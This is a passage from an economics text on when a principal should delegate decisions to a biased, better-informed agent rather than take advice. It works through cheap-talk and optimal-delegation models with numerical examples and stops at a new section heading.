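The principal has a further reason to keep control if she has information of her own. Garfagnini and colleagues give the example of a bank whose underwriters decide on loans that a loan officer brings in. The underwriters reject a loan if their own evidence is very bad and accept it if their evidence is very good, whatever the officer recommends. Otherwise, they follow his recommendation. Letting him decide only these intermediate cases would give the same result, provided that his advice is limited to "accept" or "reject".

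If the officer can send more than two messages, advice is better than that kind of delegation. He might distinguish a strong recommendation from a weak one, and the underwriters could then act on a weak one only if their own evidence were fairly good. Requiring both sides to vote in favor is worse than either arrangement, because the officer knows that a loan also needs the underwriters' approval and so he can be less careful with his own vote.

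### When the agent's favorite action gives little away

A principal with many options may also end up following the agent exactly. The investor could correct her adviser's recommendation because she could work out her own preferred share from his. A patient whose doctor recommends an operation learns which treatment the doctor prefers, but not how the other treatments would turn out.

Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, build a model on this difference. Each action leads to an outcome, and the principal wants an outcome of 0 while the agent wants b. The agent knows the outcome of every action. The principal knows the outcome of only one, the status quo, and it is worse for her than b. She also knows that outcomes tend to move towards 0 and then past it as the action increases. The actual outcomes follow a jagged random line around that trend (a Brownian motion),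 so the outcome of one action gives only a rough idea of the outcomes of others.

The agent recommends the smallest action that produces b. The principal understands this. She knows that all smaller actions are worse for her, and that larger ones are better on average but uncertain. Suppose that each unit of extra action lowers the expected outcome by 1 and adds k to its variance. If she goes further than the recommendation by an amount s, her expected loss is

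(b − s)² + ks

and if she accepts the recommendation it is b². For small steps, the improvement in the expected outcome is worth about 2bs, and the added risk costs ks. So she accepts the recommendation as it stands when b is no larger than k/2. With k = 1 and b = 0.4, going further by 0.1 would change her expected loss from 0.16 to 0.19. She accepts, although she knows that the recommendation serves the agent and that some action further on is better for her.

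The outcome is then what the agent would have chosen with full authority. The agent has no reason to be vague, because a precise recommendation gets it what it wants.

If b is larger than k/2, the principal would choose an action beyond the recommended one. The agent, expecting this, would adjust its recommendation to compensate, and precise advice would break down much as it does in Crawford and Sobel's model. With a limited range of actions, however, the agent can obtain its favorite action even with a larger bias. There may be no action that brings the outcome all the way down to b. The agent then recommends the action that comes closest, which is also the best one for the principal, and any action beyond it is worse. The principal cannot tell whether this is the case, so overruling the agent is riskier. Aybas and Callander show that for any bias smaller than the status quo outcome, the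 agent obtains its favorite action if the range of actions is small enough.

They also give a simpler example in which the actions are whole numbers. When the agent recommends n, the outcome is b, and the principal's ideal action is either n + 1 or n + 2. Every action other than n and the ideal one gives an outcome of 100b. If the two possibilities are equally likely, guessing between them gives her an expected loss of 5,000b², compared with b² for following the recommendation. She therefore follows it, even though she knows that a higher number would be better for her.

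The agent keeps its power only where a small correction is risky for the principal, as it is along the jagged line. It is not enough that she is unsure how to respond. In another of their examples, her ideal action is either b above the recommendation or b below it. With squared losses, she accepts the recommendation only if the two are exactly equally likely. If she thinks "above" has a 60% chance, she acts 0.2b above the recommendation. The agent foresees this and no longer recommends the action it wants.

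Other equilibria exist besides the one in which the agent gets its way, since the principal can always treat the recommendation as noise. Aybas and Callander favor this one because, in any equilibrium with a different outcome, the agent could gain by making a credible announcement in plain language. That condition is demanding, since people who have reason to distrust an expert may not believe the announcement. But the mechanism does not look unusual, because others have found the same equivalence between advice and delegation under quite different assumptions. In Deimen and Szalay's model of two divisions in a firm, the informed division gets its way whichever of them has formal authority. In *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), where the principal can choose an agent whose prior beliefs suit her, advice performs as well as delegation.

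In these models, a principal who keeps the final say never has to accept a recommendation that is worse for her, on average, than acting without it. This protects her if the agent's bias turns out to be extreme, but the agent can still take much of any gain from the advice. In Aybas and Callander's equilibrium, a larger bias makes the principal worse off and the agent better off, while in Crawford and Sobel's model it makes the advice vaguer, which hurts both. So if a board approves every proposal from its chief executive, we cannot conclude that their interests agree or that the directors have stopped evaluating the proposals.

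Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel argued in 1987 that a legislature can gain by restricting its own right to amend a committee's bills, because the committee then has more reason to gain expertise and use it. Aybas and Callander suggest that in complex environments the principal would instead want an institution that weakens the expert's influence over her.

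## Can the principal delegate and still limit the agent?

A principal can delegate a decision and still limit the agent's options. In Holmström's version of the problem, she chooses a set of allowed actions and the agent picks from it. If she allows only one action, she is in effect deciding without the agent. If she allows every action, she delegates fully. Between these extremes, the set might be every action below a cap, a short menu, or two ranges with a gap between them.

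Holmström proved that a best set exists. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, also credit him with showing that the best set in the uniform-quadratic model is a single interval, but Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, say that he considered only intervals and did not work out the best one in general. The answer for the uniform-quadratic model is undisputed and takes only a few lines to derive.

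### The best cap

Suppose the investor would pick 50% if she decided without advice, and she tells her adviser that he may go lower. With a bias of 0.1, he goes lower only when the right share is below 40%. If the right share is 30%, he picks 40%, which she also prefers to 50%. When an agent who always wants more asks for less, the principal has no reason to refuse, so she needs only an upper limit.

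Let the cap be c. The agent picks its favorite action, x + b, as long as that is below c, and picks c in all higher states. The cap therefore binds in the states from c − b to 1. Raising it a little raises the action by the same small amount in all of those states. That helps the principal where c is below the state and hurts her where c is above it. With squared losses, the two effects balance when the cap equals the average state in which it binds:

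c = (c − b + 1)/2, and therefore c = 1 − b

At this cap, the agent has a free choice in the lowest 1 − 2b of the states and misses by b in each. In the top 2b, the action sits in the middle of the range, so the average squared miss is (2b)²/12, or b²/3. Adding the two parts gives

principal's loss = (1 − 2b)b² + 2b × b²/3 = b² − 4b³/3

With b = 0.1, the investor should set the limit at 90%. The adviser gets the share he wants whenever the right share is below 80%, and otherwise he invests 90%.

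| Bias | Best cap | Loss with the best cap | Loss with full delegation | Loss with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0023 | 0.0025 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.040 | 0.061 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

For small biases, the cap improves little on full delegation. It helps much more at b = 0.3, where full delegation is worse than deciding without the agent's information. There, a 70% cap reduces the investor's loss to 0.054.

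The principal gains from granting some discretion whenever the bias is below 1/2. Her gain over deciding blind is 1/12 − b² + 4b³/3, or (1 − 2b)²(1 + 4b)/12, which is positive until b reaches 1/2. At that point the agent wants an action of at least 1/2 in every state, so the agent would never go below the action the principal would choose on her own, even if allowed to.

A badly chosen cap can be worse than none. If the investor sets a cap of 70% for the adviser whose bias is 0.1, her loss is 0.0153, compared with 0.010 without a cap, because many clients who should hold 80% or 90% end up with 70%. At this bias, any cap below 80% is worse than no cap. Setting the cap too high does less harm, since even a cap of 100% gives a loss of 0.0093, slightly less than with no cap.

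The rule that the cap should equal the average of the states in which it binds also holds for many distributions of the state that are not uniform. Alonso and Matouschek show that, under this rule, a smaller bias always means a higher cap. More uncertainty about the state can raise or lower the cap, because spreading out the possible states can move the average of those above a given point in either direction. More uncertainty therefore does not always justify giving the agent more freedom, even if one might expect it to make the agent's knowledge more valuable.

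### Why one interval is usually enough

The principal could also forbid some actions in the middle, leaving a gap of width 2h somewhere below the cap. An agent whose favorite action falls inside the gap has to move to the nearer edge. It moves down, towards what the principal wants, if its favorite is in the lower half of the gap, and up, away from what she wants, if its favorite is in the upper half. With evenly spread states, these moves cancel on average, so the average miss is still b. But the miss now varies from state to state, which adds h²/3 to her expected loss in the affected states.

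The result changes when low states are much more common than high ones, because then more of the moves go down than up. If the probability of a state falls at a proportional rate r as the state rises, a narrow gap reduces the average miss by about rh²/6. This lowers the squared loss by 2b times as much, so the net effect of the gap is to add about

(h²/3)(1 − rb)

The gap helps only if r is greater than 1/b. With b = 0.1, this means the probability of a state would have to fall by almost two thirds every time the state rose by 0.1. Alonso and Matouschek prove that a cap alone is best whenever rb stays below 1 everywhere. They also prove that this is true for almost all common distributions once the bias is small enough.

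If rb is above 1 everywhere, the principal should not delegate at all. Suppose most clients should hold almost nothing in the fund, and the right share follows an exponential distribution with an average of 5%. Then r is 20, and with b = 0.1, rb is 2. The adviser would want every client to hold at least 10%, twice the 5% that an uninformed investor would choose for herself.

A cap also rules out higher actions that the principal would sometimes prefer. With a limit of 90%, the investor might consider also allowing 100%, for the clients who need it. The adviser would choose 100% whenever his favorite share was above 95%, and so whenever the right share was above 85%. The investor prefers 100% to 90% only when the right share is above 95%. On balance, the extra option would raise her loss from 0.0087 to 0.0094.

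In 2013, Amador and Bagwell extended both tests to a wide class of payoffs: the principal must not gain from leaving a gap in the options below the cap or from adding options above it. For payoffs other than squared losses, the first test also depends on how much the principal dislikes variation compared with the agent. A principal who dislikes it less loses less from the variation that a gap creates. When the ratio between the two parties' dislike of variation is the same everywhere, as it is with squared losses, passing both tests is necessary as well as sufficient for the cap to be optimal.

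### When the allowed set should have a gap

So far the agent has wanted more than the principal by the same amount in every state. Gaps become useful when the bias depends strongly on the state. An example is the earlier adviser who wants everybody to hold about half of their wealth in the fund. Suppose he favors 37.5% for a client who should hold nothing and 62.5% for one who should hold everything, with a straight line in between. He then wants clients who should hold less than half to hold more than is best for them, and clients who should hold more than half to hold less.

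If the agent decides freely, the average loss is 0.047. If the investor allows only two shares, 25% and 75%, the agent picks 25% whenever the right share is below 50% and 75% whenever it is above. Each option is the middle of its half, so the loss falls to (1/2)²/12, or 0.021. The gap around 50% works because it moves nearly all the clients in the direction the principal wants, with cautious clients moving to a lower share and bold clients to a higher one. With a constant bias, half of the moves would go the wrong way.

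Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, showed that with enough disagreement the best rule jumps from one action to another, leaving a gap the agent can't choose from. If states are evenly spread, losses are squared and the two parties agree at the midpoint, a gap there helps the principal when the agent's favorite action moves less than half as much with the state as the principal's does. For the adviser above, it moves a quarter as much. Melumad and Shibano also found that with enough disagreement the agent is worse off when the principal starts to use its information. This adviser's average loss, for example, is 0.005 if the investor ignores him and puts 50% in the fund, and 0.036 if he has to choose between 25% and 75%.

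Sometimes the best set of allowed actions gives the agent free choice except for a gap. In *Generalized Delegation*, Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025) work through a case in which the agent wants the action to rise steadily with the state, from 0 to 1. The principal's favorite action is 0 in the lower states and 1 in the higher ones, and it rises from 0 to 1 over a band in the middle. If that band covers the middle quarter of the states, she should allow actions up to about 0.07 and from about 0.93, and forbid the rest. As with the cap, each edge of the gap equals the average of her favorite actions over the states in which that edge binds.

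Alonso and Matouschek characterized the best set for biases that vary with the state in any way, and showed that an interval is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. That makes the plain cap a reasonable default for an agent whose bias is modest and fairly steady. A principal should consider a menu of distinct options when the agent tends to water down every decision. (Ball and Gao find another use for gaps, which is to encourage an agent to go and learn the state.)

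### Keeping to the limits

Restricted delegation works only if the principal respects the agent's choices afterwards. If she has set the best cap, she has no reason to raise it when the adviser calls to say that a client needs 100%. He would like more than 90% whenever the right share is above 80%, so she learns from his call only that the right share is between 80% and 100%. The average of that range is 90%, which is already the cap. He cannot credibly be more precise, because informative advice requires a range wider than 4b, and this one is only 2b wide.

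The adviser's choice is below the cap eight times out of ten. In those cases the principal can work out the right share exactly from the choice, so she is tempted to correct it, which would reduce her loss by b², or 0.01. Once the adviser expects her to correct the choice, they are back to advice with two ranges, and her loss rises from 0.0087 to 0.031.

In *Relational Delegation*, the principal can commit only through her reputation. She faces a new agent in every period, and each agent knows how she treated the earlier ones. If she ever breaks her promise and overrules an agent, all later agents expect her to do it again, and she has to rely on ordinary advice from then on. With b = 0.1, overruling the agent gains her 0.01 today and loses her 0.022 in every later period. She keeps her promise if she values a loss in the next period at 31% or more of the same loss today. With b = 0.3, the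 gain is 0.09 and the later loss only 0.029 per period, so the figure rises to 75%. A promise not to overrule the agent is therefore easiest to believe when the bias is small, and Alonso and Matouschek prove that under mild conditions the principal can always sustain the cap if the bias is small enough.

A principal who cares less about the future cannot let the agent choose freely within any interval of actions, because the agent would overshoot her preferred action by b, which is more than she will tolerate. She can still offer a menu of separate actions, each somewhat higher than she would like. If she will tolerate only a small overshoot q, each range that the agent reveals is 4(b − q) longer than the last, as if the agent's bias were b − q. With b = 0.1 and q = 0.02, three ranges fit instead of the two that fit when q = 0, and her loss falls from 0.031 to 0.027. Alonso and Matouschek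 compare this to a dean who lets a department make two junior offers or one senior offer, but not three junior offers, even when the junior candidates are strong.

Such a principal may do better to give up the decision permanently, if the law or the structure of the organization allows it. With b = 0.1, her loss is then 0.010, far less than 0.027. Full delegation is never the best arrangement for a principal who can keep her promises, since she could at least forbid actions above 1, which she does not want in any state. Dessein compared full delegation only with advice. But when the bias is small, most of the benefit comes from letting the agent's choice stand, so a principal who can guarantee that only by giving up all control loses little by having no cap.

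Many firms let managers approve spending up to a certain amount and leave larger projects to their superiors. This has the same effect as a cap, because a superior who knows only that the manager wants to exceed the limit will choose the average of what the large projects need. If the theory explains these rules, such firms should spend too much on small projects and too little on the largest ones. The rules are weak evidence for the theory, because a firm might also set a threshold to save senior managers' time.

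### Giving up one of two linked decisions

A principal with two related decisions can also limit the agent by delegating one and keeping the other, without committing to how she will make the one she keeps. Alonso (2009), in *Shared Control and Strategic Communication*, studies when this improves the agent's advice about the decision she keeps.

In his model, profit depends on two activities, y₁ and y₂, which should both be higher when the state x is higher:

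profit = constant − (y₁ − x)² − (y₂ − x)² + 2g·y₁·y₂

The activities are complements if g is positive, meaning that more of one makes the other more worthwhile, and substitutes if g is negative. A firm's spending on information technology and the variety of its products may be complements. The agent wants both activities to be set as if the state were (1 + s)x, so its bias is proportional to the state.

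Let s be 0.25. If the principal keeps both decisions, the agent would like her to believe that the state is 25% higher than it is. Now suppose it controls y₂. It will set y₂ higher than she would, and she knows this. If the activities are complements, a high y₂ makes a higher y₁ worthwhile for her too, so she raises y₁ of her own accord. The agent then has less need to exaggerate. The overstatement it would like her to believe falls from s to

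s/(1 + g(1 + s))

which is about 15% when g is 0.5. The variance that remains after the agent's advice drops from 25% of the original to 17%. With substitutes the principal reacts the other way, cutting y₁ to make up for the high y₂, and the agent has more reason to exaggerate. With g = −0.3, the overstatement it would like rises to 40%.

Better advice helps the principal only if it outweighs the bias in the decision she has given up. With g = 0.5 and s = 0.25, her expected loss, in multiples of the variance of the state, is 1.00 if she keeps both decisions, 1.00 if she delegates both and 0.84 if she shares control. Sharing is best for values of s between 0.20 and about 0.34. Delegating both decisions is best below that range, and keeping both is best above it. Alonso shows that if the quality of advice did not depend on who controlled each decision, sharing would never be strictly better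 than both alternatives, so its entire advantage comes from what the agent is willing to reveal.

He also finds that sharing is never best when the activities are substitutes, or when the agent wants the activities to respond less to the state than the principal does. In the second case, giving up one of two complementary decisions still improves the advice. But an agent who wants to understate the state gives poorer advice to begin with, and the improvement is too small to make up for losing control of that decision.

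## What happens when the agent does not know everything that matters?

A financial adviser may know a fund's expected return exactly and still not know that his client is about to buy a house. The share of her money that she should put in the fund depends on both facts. Agastya, Bag and Chakraborty (2014), in *Communication and authority with a partially informed expert*, extended Crawford and Sobel's model to such agents. They found that residual uncertainty, meaning what the agent does not know, can make advice better, even fully honest, or worse, depending on a number they call the effective bias. They also found that giving the decision to the informed party may be a mistake, however close the two parties' preferences are. Adding one extra fact to the uniform-quadratic model is enough to illustrate each result.

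### The effective bias

Suppose the investor's best share is x, as before, and the adviser would like her to hold x + g. The gap g depends on something he has not yet learned. His firm, say, will announce next month whether it wants client money in this fund or out of it, and he has to advise her today. He can only average over the possible gaps. With squared losses, his expected loss from an action a is

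average of (a − x − g)² = (a − x − average gap)² + variance of g

The variance is the same whatever action she takes, so it cannot affect what he wants her to do. He behaves exactly like an adviser whose bias is the average gap, so the average gap is his effective bias.

If the gap is +0.25 or −0.25 with equal odds, the effective bias is zero. Recommending 10 points too much would leave him 15 points from his eventual favorite half of the time and 35 points away the other half. His expected loss would be 0.0725, compared with 0.0625 if he told the truth. So he tells the truth, and the investor learns the exact share. She could also let him decide and lose nothing, because he would pick x. An adviser who knew for certain that he wanted 25 points more would have told her nothing, and delegating to him would have cost her 0.0625. (An adviser who knows which way he leans, when she does not, is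 a different problem and comes later.)

The conflict returns when the odds are uneven. If the bias has a 60% chance of being +0.25 and a 40% chance of being −0.25, the effective bias is 0.05. The investor then loses 0.016 with advice and 0.0025 with delegation, the same as with any adviser whose bias is 0.05.

Residual uncertainty can also ruin advice that would have been good. Suppose an adviser does not know whether he will agree with his client or want 50 points more than she does, and the two are equally likely. If they both knew that he agreed with her, he would tell her everything. Because he does not know, his effective bias is 0.25, which is just large enough to make his advice worthless.

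### Why the riskiness drops out, and when it does not

Agastya and colleagues state that the quality of advice does not depend on how risky the residual uncertainty is if losses are squared or the uncertainty is symmetric. The formula above shows why for squared losses. Gaps of ±0.25 and ±0.01 both average to zero, so the adviser is honest in both cases. The larger gap makes him worse off, but by the same amount whatever he says.

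In the symmetric case, suppose that the adviser minds overshooting and undershooting equally, though his losses need not be squared. He is then indifferent between two shares that lie equally far above and below x plus the average gap, because any gap that would bring him closer to the upper share has an equally likely mirror image that would bring him closer to the lower one. The same condition fixed the boundaries between ranges when he knew everything, so the ranges stay where they were.

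When neither condition holds, the missing fact can create a bias between two parties who want the same thing. A city has to set a budget for a bridge. Its engineer knows the cost of the structure, x, but neither she nor the city treasurer knows how much the ground conditions will add, z. Both want the budget to equal the final cost, x + z. The treasurer's loss is the squared error, because a very large miss does him disproportionate harm, and the engineer's loss is the absolute error.

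Let z follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so that it is usually small but occasionally very large. To minimize the average squared error, the treasurer should add the mean of z, which is 1. To minimize the average absolute error, the engineer should add the median, the value that z exceeds half of the time, because above it another pound in the budget is more likely to increase the error than to reduce it. The median here is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, so the engineer wants a budget about 0.31 lower than the treasurer does, although they would agree if they both learned z.

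If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, in the same units, that gap is large enough that she can't credibly tell the treasurer anything about x. The engineer with the most expensive structure, x = 1, has the best reason to speak up. If she proves that x = 1, the treasurer sets a budget of 2 and her expected error is 0.736. If he ignores her and budgets 1.5, her expected error is 0.713. She therefore prefers to be ignored, and no division of x into ranges is credible.

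Letting her set the budget does not help the treasurer either. It would add 0.31², or 0.094, to the unavoidable loss from the variance of z, whereas guessing x would add 0.083. He should decide without her, even though they have the same target and she knows more.

The size of the disagreement here depends heavily on the riskiness. The disagreement shrinks to 0.03 if the ground costs are a tenth as large, and it would vanish if they were symmetrically distributed, because the mean would then equal the median. In Dilmé's example of lopsided losses, the blurred observation created a small bias in the same way, by turning a disagreement about how bad different mistakes are into one about which action to take.

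### When the principal knows the missing fact

The investor who may buy a house will know her plans before she has to act. Her circumstances change the right share by an amount z, which has an average of zero and a variance of s², and which we assume is unrelated to the fund's return. Her best share is now x + z, and the adviser's is x + z + b.

If she keeps control, she hears the adviser's report, learns her circumstances, z, and picks the share equal to z plus the midpoint of the range he reported. Since z moves both parties' favorite shares by the same amount, it doesn't change what he wants her to believe about x. He therefore reports the same ranges as before, and her loss is the ordinary loss from advice.

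If she delegates instead, and he has to choose without knowing z, he picks x + b. That misses her favorite by b − z, and her expected loss is

b² + s²

Control is therefore better whenever s² exceeds the loss from advice minus b².

| Bias | Loss with retained control | Loss with full delegation | Control wins once s² exceeds | Standard deviation of z at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 + s² | 0.0032 | 0.057 |
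| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0025 + s² | 0.013 | 0.116 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.01 + s² | 0.021 | 0.144 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.04 + s² | 0.021 | 0.144 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.0625 + s² | 0.021 | 0.144 |

With a bias of 0.1, the investor should keep the decision if her circumstances typically move the right share by more than about 14 points. When the bias is small, b² is negligible and the threshold for s² is close to b/3. Arve and Honryo (2025), in *Delegation in Teams*, show that the loss from advice is never more than b/3 when the state has a range of 1, so keeping control is better at any bias if s² is above b/3.

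Close preferences alone therefore cannot settle whether she should delegate. With b = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.04 for z, the loss is 0.0017 from delegation and 0.0033 from advice, so she should delegate. If the standard deviation rises to 0.07, the loss from delegation rises to 0.0050, and she should keep the decision. However small the bias, the choice depends on how much the missing facts matter. If s² is fixed and the bias keeps shrinking, keeping control is eventually better, because the loss from advice goes to zero while the loss from delegation falls only to s². In Dessein's model, by contrast, advice did worst relative to delegation when the bias was very small.

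A larger bias can be a reason to delegate. Let s² be 0.015. At b = 0.05, the principal's expected loss is 0.0159 with advice and 0.0175 with delegation, so she keeps control. At b = 0.1, the loss rises to 0.031 with advice but only to 0.025 with delegation, so she delegates. At b = 0.3, she should keep the decision again, since her loss is 0.083 if she decides without the agent and 0.105 if she delegates. If the standard deviation of z is above 0.144, which is half that of the state, she should not delegate at any bias.

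The reversal occurs only if the principal knows something that the agent does not. If neither of them learns z in time, her loss rises by s² under both arrangements, so the comparison does not change. Whether the adviser cares about her house makes no difference. Suppose he wants her to hold x + b whatever her plans are. He cannot foresee her correction for z, which is zero on average, so he reports the same ranges, and he would make the same choice if he were in charge. With b = 0, such an adviser tells her the whole truth, so she loses nothing by keeping control and s² by delegating. Habermacher (2022), in *Authority and Specialization under Informational Interdependence*, similarly summarizes the work of Agastya and colleagues as showing that residual uncertainty can improve what the agent transmits, which can make keeping control the better choice.

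### Can she not just tell him?

The investor could delegate and explain her plans to the adviser, but she would then have the same problem he has when he advises her. She knows that he will go 10 points higher than she likes, so she has a reason to sound more cautious than she is, and he has a reason to discount what she says.

Suppose z is spread evenly over an interval of width L. The algebra is the same as for his advice, so what she says about z is credible only if L is above 4b, which is 0.4 when b is 0.1. Below that, he learns nothing from her and the earlier calculation still applies. Above it, she can credibly tell him whether her need for cash is large or small, which reduces her loss from delegating. When b is 0.1, she does better to keep the decision once L exceeds 0.5 if she cannot talk to him, or 0.72 if she can.

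When L is 1, the principal's fact matters as much as the agent's. Either of them would learn equally little from the other before deciding, but the agent's decision would also be biased, so the principal should keep control whatever the bias is. She should delegate only if what he knows matters more than what she knows, by enough to make up for the loss from his bias, b².

Harris and Raviv (2005), in *Allocation of Decision-making Authority*, studied this two-sided problem in a firm. A chief executive and a division manager each have private information about the most profitable level of investment, and the manager also wants a bigger division. Neither tells the other everything. The executive is more likely to delegate when the manager's information is more important, and less likely when her own is. Harris and Raviv also found that in some circumstances a worse conflict of interest makes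 her more willing to delegate. This can happen when the conflict damages the advice faster than it damages the delegated decision, as in the example with s² = 0.015.

In Harris and Raviv's model, the executive may decide whether to delegate after seeing her own information. In some situations she would rather commit to an arrangement beforehand, because a later choice can reveal some of what she knows to the manager. Choosing afterwards also means that delegated projects are not a random sample of all projects. Harris and Raviv show that, under certain conditions, average investment is lower when the manager decides, even though he wants to spend more than the executive does. Anyone who tried to measure managers' bias by comparing delegated investments with the rest could therefore wrongly conclude that managers prefer to spend less.

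The investor has one more option if her fact can be separated from his. She could let the adviser set the share for a client in average circumstances and promise to adjust it only for her house. He would set x + b, she would add z, and her loss would be b², the same as if he had known everything. At b = 0.1 that is 0.01, a third of her loss from taking advice. The difficulty is that she could break her promise by also taking off 10 points for his bias and telling him that they were for the house.

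### When a third person knows it

Often neither the principal nor the agent has the missing fact, but a colleague does, and whoever makes the decision has to get it from them. In Arve and Honryo's model, several agents each know one fact, the best action for the principal is the sum of the facts, and each agent has a known bias. A principal who keeps control loses a little information in each conversation with an agent. If she delegates to one of the agents, her loss is the square of his bias plus the loss from whatever he fails to learn from the others. How much he learns from each of them depends on the difference between their two biases, not on how large either bias is.

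This can make delegation attractive when it otherwise would not be. For example, an engineer with a bias of 0.3, whose fact is spread over a range of 1, is slightly too biased to be given the decision if he is the only agent. Suppose there is also a marketing manager with a bias of 0.4 and an equally important fact. Neither would tell the principal anything useful, so the principal's loss from deciding herself is now 0.167. But the two agents' biases differ by only 0.1. If the engineer decides, the marketing manager can tell him whether her fact is in the lower 30% of its range or above it, and the principal's loss falls to 0.3² + 0.031, or 0.121.

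By the same reasoning, the principal can do better by keeping the decision when the agents' biases are in opposite directions. Suppose the engineer's bias is 0.1 and the marketing manager's is −0.1. The principal would delegate to either one if that person were her only agent. With both present, her loss is 0.062 if she listens to both and decides herself, and 0.071 if she delegates to the engineer, who then hears from a colleague whose bias differs from his by 0.2.

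Arve and Honryo show that when two agents hold equally important facts, the principal should, if delegating, choose the one with the smaller bias. This is not always true with three or more agents, because one whose bias is in the middle of the group may learn enough from the others to make up for having a larger bias.

### When the principal has her own estimate of the agent's fact

The adviser did not know about the house. The investor might instead read up on the fund and form her own rough estimate of something he does know. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) shows that this often makes his advice less informative and can leave her worse off, even though she can check what he says against her estimate.

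Her opening example has three equally likely states, 0, 1/2 and 1, and an expert with a bias of 1/3. A decision maker with no information of her own can learn from him whether the state is 0. When it is, he would like an action of 1/3. He tells the truth because she then picks 0, which is closer to 1/3 than the 3/4 she would pick if he claimed the state was one of the other two. When the state is 1/2 or 1, she cannot tell which, so she picks 3/4. Her expected loss is 1/24, or about 0.042.

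Now suppose she gets a free private signal that shows the correct state 70% of the time. When the state is 0, the expert knows that her signal will probably be low. If he claims that the state is not 0, she will pick 1/2 with probability 0.7 and 0.65 with probability 0.3. Both choices are much closer to the 1/3 he wants than the 3/4 she would have picked without the signal. His loss is now about 0.05 if he lies and 0.11 if he tells the truth, so he lies. She can no longer believe anything he says and has to rely on the signal alone, which raises her loss by about 70%, to 6/85, or about 0.071.

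Moreno de Barreda identifies two effects of the decision maker's own signal. The first, the information effect, is that the signal pulls her action towards the truth, so an exaggeration is less likely to take her much too far. She relies on the signal most when the message is vague, which makes vague messages more attractive to send. The second, the risk effect, is that the signal makes her response less predictable, especially after a vague message. A cautious expert dislikes this, so it pushes him towards greater precision. With squared losses and signals that err equally in both directions, the information effect is stronger in the cases that determine whether he can communicate anything. For any such signal, there are biases below 1/4 at which advice that would be informative without the signal becomes worthless. For any bias, a sufficiently precise signal ends all communication.

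Suppose that states are evenly spread, the bias is 0.05 and the decision maker has a normally distributed signal with a standard deviation of 0.3. The signal lowers the boundaries between the expert's three ranges from 0.133 and 0.467 to 0.086 and 0.39, which lengthens the top range, already the longest. The poorer advice adds 0.0054 to her loss and the information in the signal removes 0.0051, so her loss rises from 0.0159 to 0.0162. She would be slightly better off without the signal, even though it is free. She gains from a signal of this type only when its standard deviation is below about 0.17. Below about 0.09 the expert tells her nothing, but she still does well because she hardly needs him.

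The decision maker might wish to promise not to look at her own signal. As with the earlier commitments, this promise is hard to keep, because once she has the advice she always does better by looking. Charging her for the signal may not help. Suppose the price leads her to buy it after a vague "high" but not after a more precise "low". An expert whose information lies on the boundary between the two messages wants her to be better informed, so he now has a reason to say "high". Moreno de Barreda finds that for biases between 1/12 and 1/4, some prices make advice even less informative than it is when the signal is free.

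These results can fail if the expert dislikes large misses far more than squared losses imply, because the risk effect can then dominate. In one of her examples, the expert's loss is the sixth power of the miss and his bias is 1/4. He would tell an uninformed decision maker nothing, but he tells one with a noisy signal whether the state is in the lowest 1.2% of the range. In a 2014 model by Ernest Lai, the decision maker knows whether the state is above or below some cutoff. Her knowledge makes the expert less forthcoming in this model too, but she always gains on balance.

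The quality of her estimate matters more than its effect on his advice when she chooses between control and delegation. In the example with a bias of 0.05, she loses 0.0025 under full delegation and 0.016 under control, with or without the noisy signal. She should keep control once the standard deviation of her estimate is smaller than the bias, because she loses at most the estimate's variance by acting on it alone.

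The effect of the principal's information therefore depends on what it is about. Knowledge of her own circumstances did not change the adviser's reports but added s² to her loss from delegating, while knowledge of his subject made him vaguer. Moreno de Barreda cites 1996 work by Joel Watson in which the two parties' information is complementary and the expert, unsure which action is best, prefers to tell the truth. *Delegation and Consultation with Contingent Information* treats the relation between the two kinds of information as a factor in both how much the agent reveals and who should decide.

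### When the agent knows his own subject less well

An agent may also have only a rough idea of the state itself, which can make his advice more honest. Suppose an adviser has a bias of 0.1 and knows only which quarter of the range contains the right share. If the investor believes him, she picks the middle of that quarter (12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% or 87.5%). He would like 10 points more than that. Naming the next quarter up would raise her choice by 25 points, leaving it 15 points above what he wants. The truth leaves it only 10 points below, so he tells the truth.

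Her expected loss is (1/4)²/12, or 0.0052. With a perfectly informed adviser of the same bias, she would lose more under every arrangement, even delegation with the best cap (0.0087). Letting the less informed adviser decide would raise her expected loss to 0.0152, because his bias would add to the loss from his ignorance.

Foerster and Habermacher (2025), in *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets*, credit Ivanov (2010) and Argenziano and colleagues (2016) with finding that Dessein's ranking may reverse when the agent is imperfectly informed. The example shows how strong the effect can be, but it depends on the investor being sure that the adviser knows so little. If the adviser had secretly learned that the right share was 24%, he would want 34%, and he would report the second quarter instead of the first, since 37.5% is much closer to 34% than 12.5% is.

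## What if the agent knows its bias and the principal does not?

An adviser who does not yet know which way his firm wants client money to move tells the truth, because the possible gaps between what he will want and what is right for his client average out. Once he knows, this reason no longer applies. Suppose he wants his client to hold either 25 points more than is right for her or 25 points less. He knows which, but she knows only that the two are equally likely.

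If she lets him decide, he picks x + b, and she loses b² whichever value b takes. Her expected loss is therefore the average of b², which has two parts:

average of b² = (average b)² + variance of b

Here the average bias is zero and the variance is 0.25², so she loses 0.0625. It doesn't help her that the two biases cancel on average, because her own share will be 25 points off in one direction or the other. She would have lost nothing if the adviser had not known which way he leaned.

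Uncertainty about the size of the bias also increases the principal's expected loss from delegating. An adviser whose bias is equally likely to be zero or 0.2 has an average bias of 0.1, but the expected loss is 0.02, twice as much as with an adviser whose bias is always 0.1. Even a rare bias can make delegating worse than deciding blind if it is large enough. If nine advisers in ten agree with her completely and the tenth wants her to hold 100 points more, delegating to one of them at random gives an average loss of 0.1, compared with 0.083 from deciding blind.

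### Advice from an adviser who may lean either way

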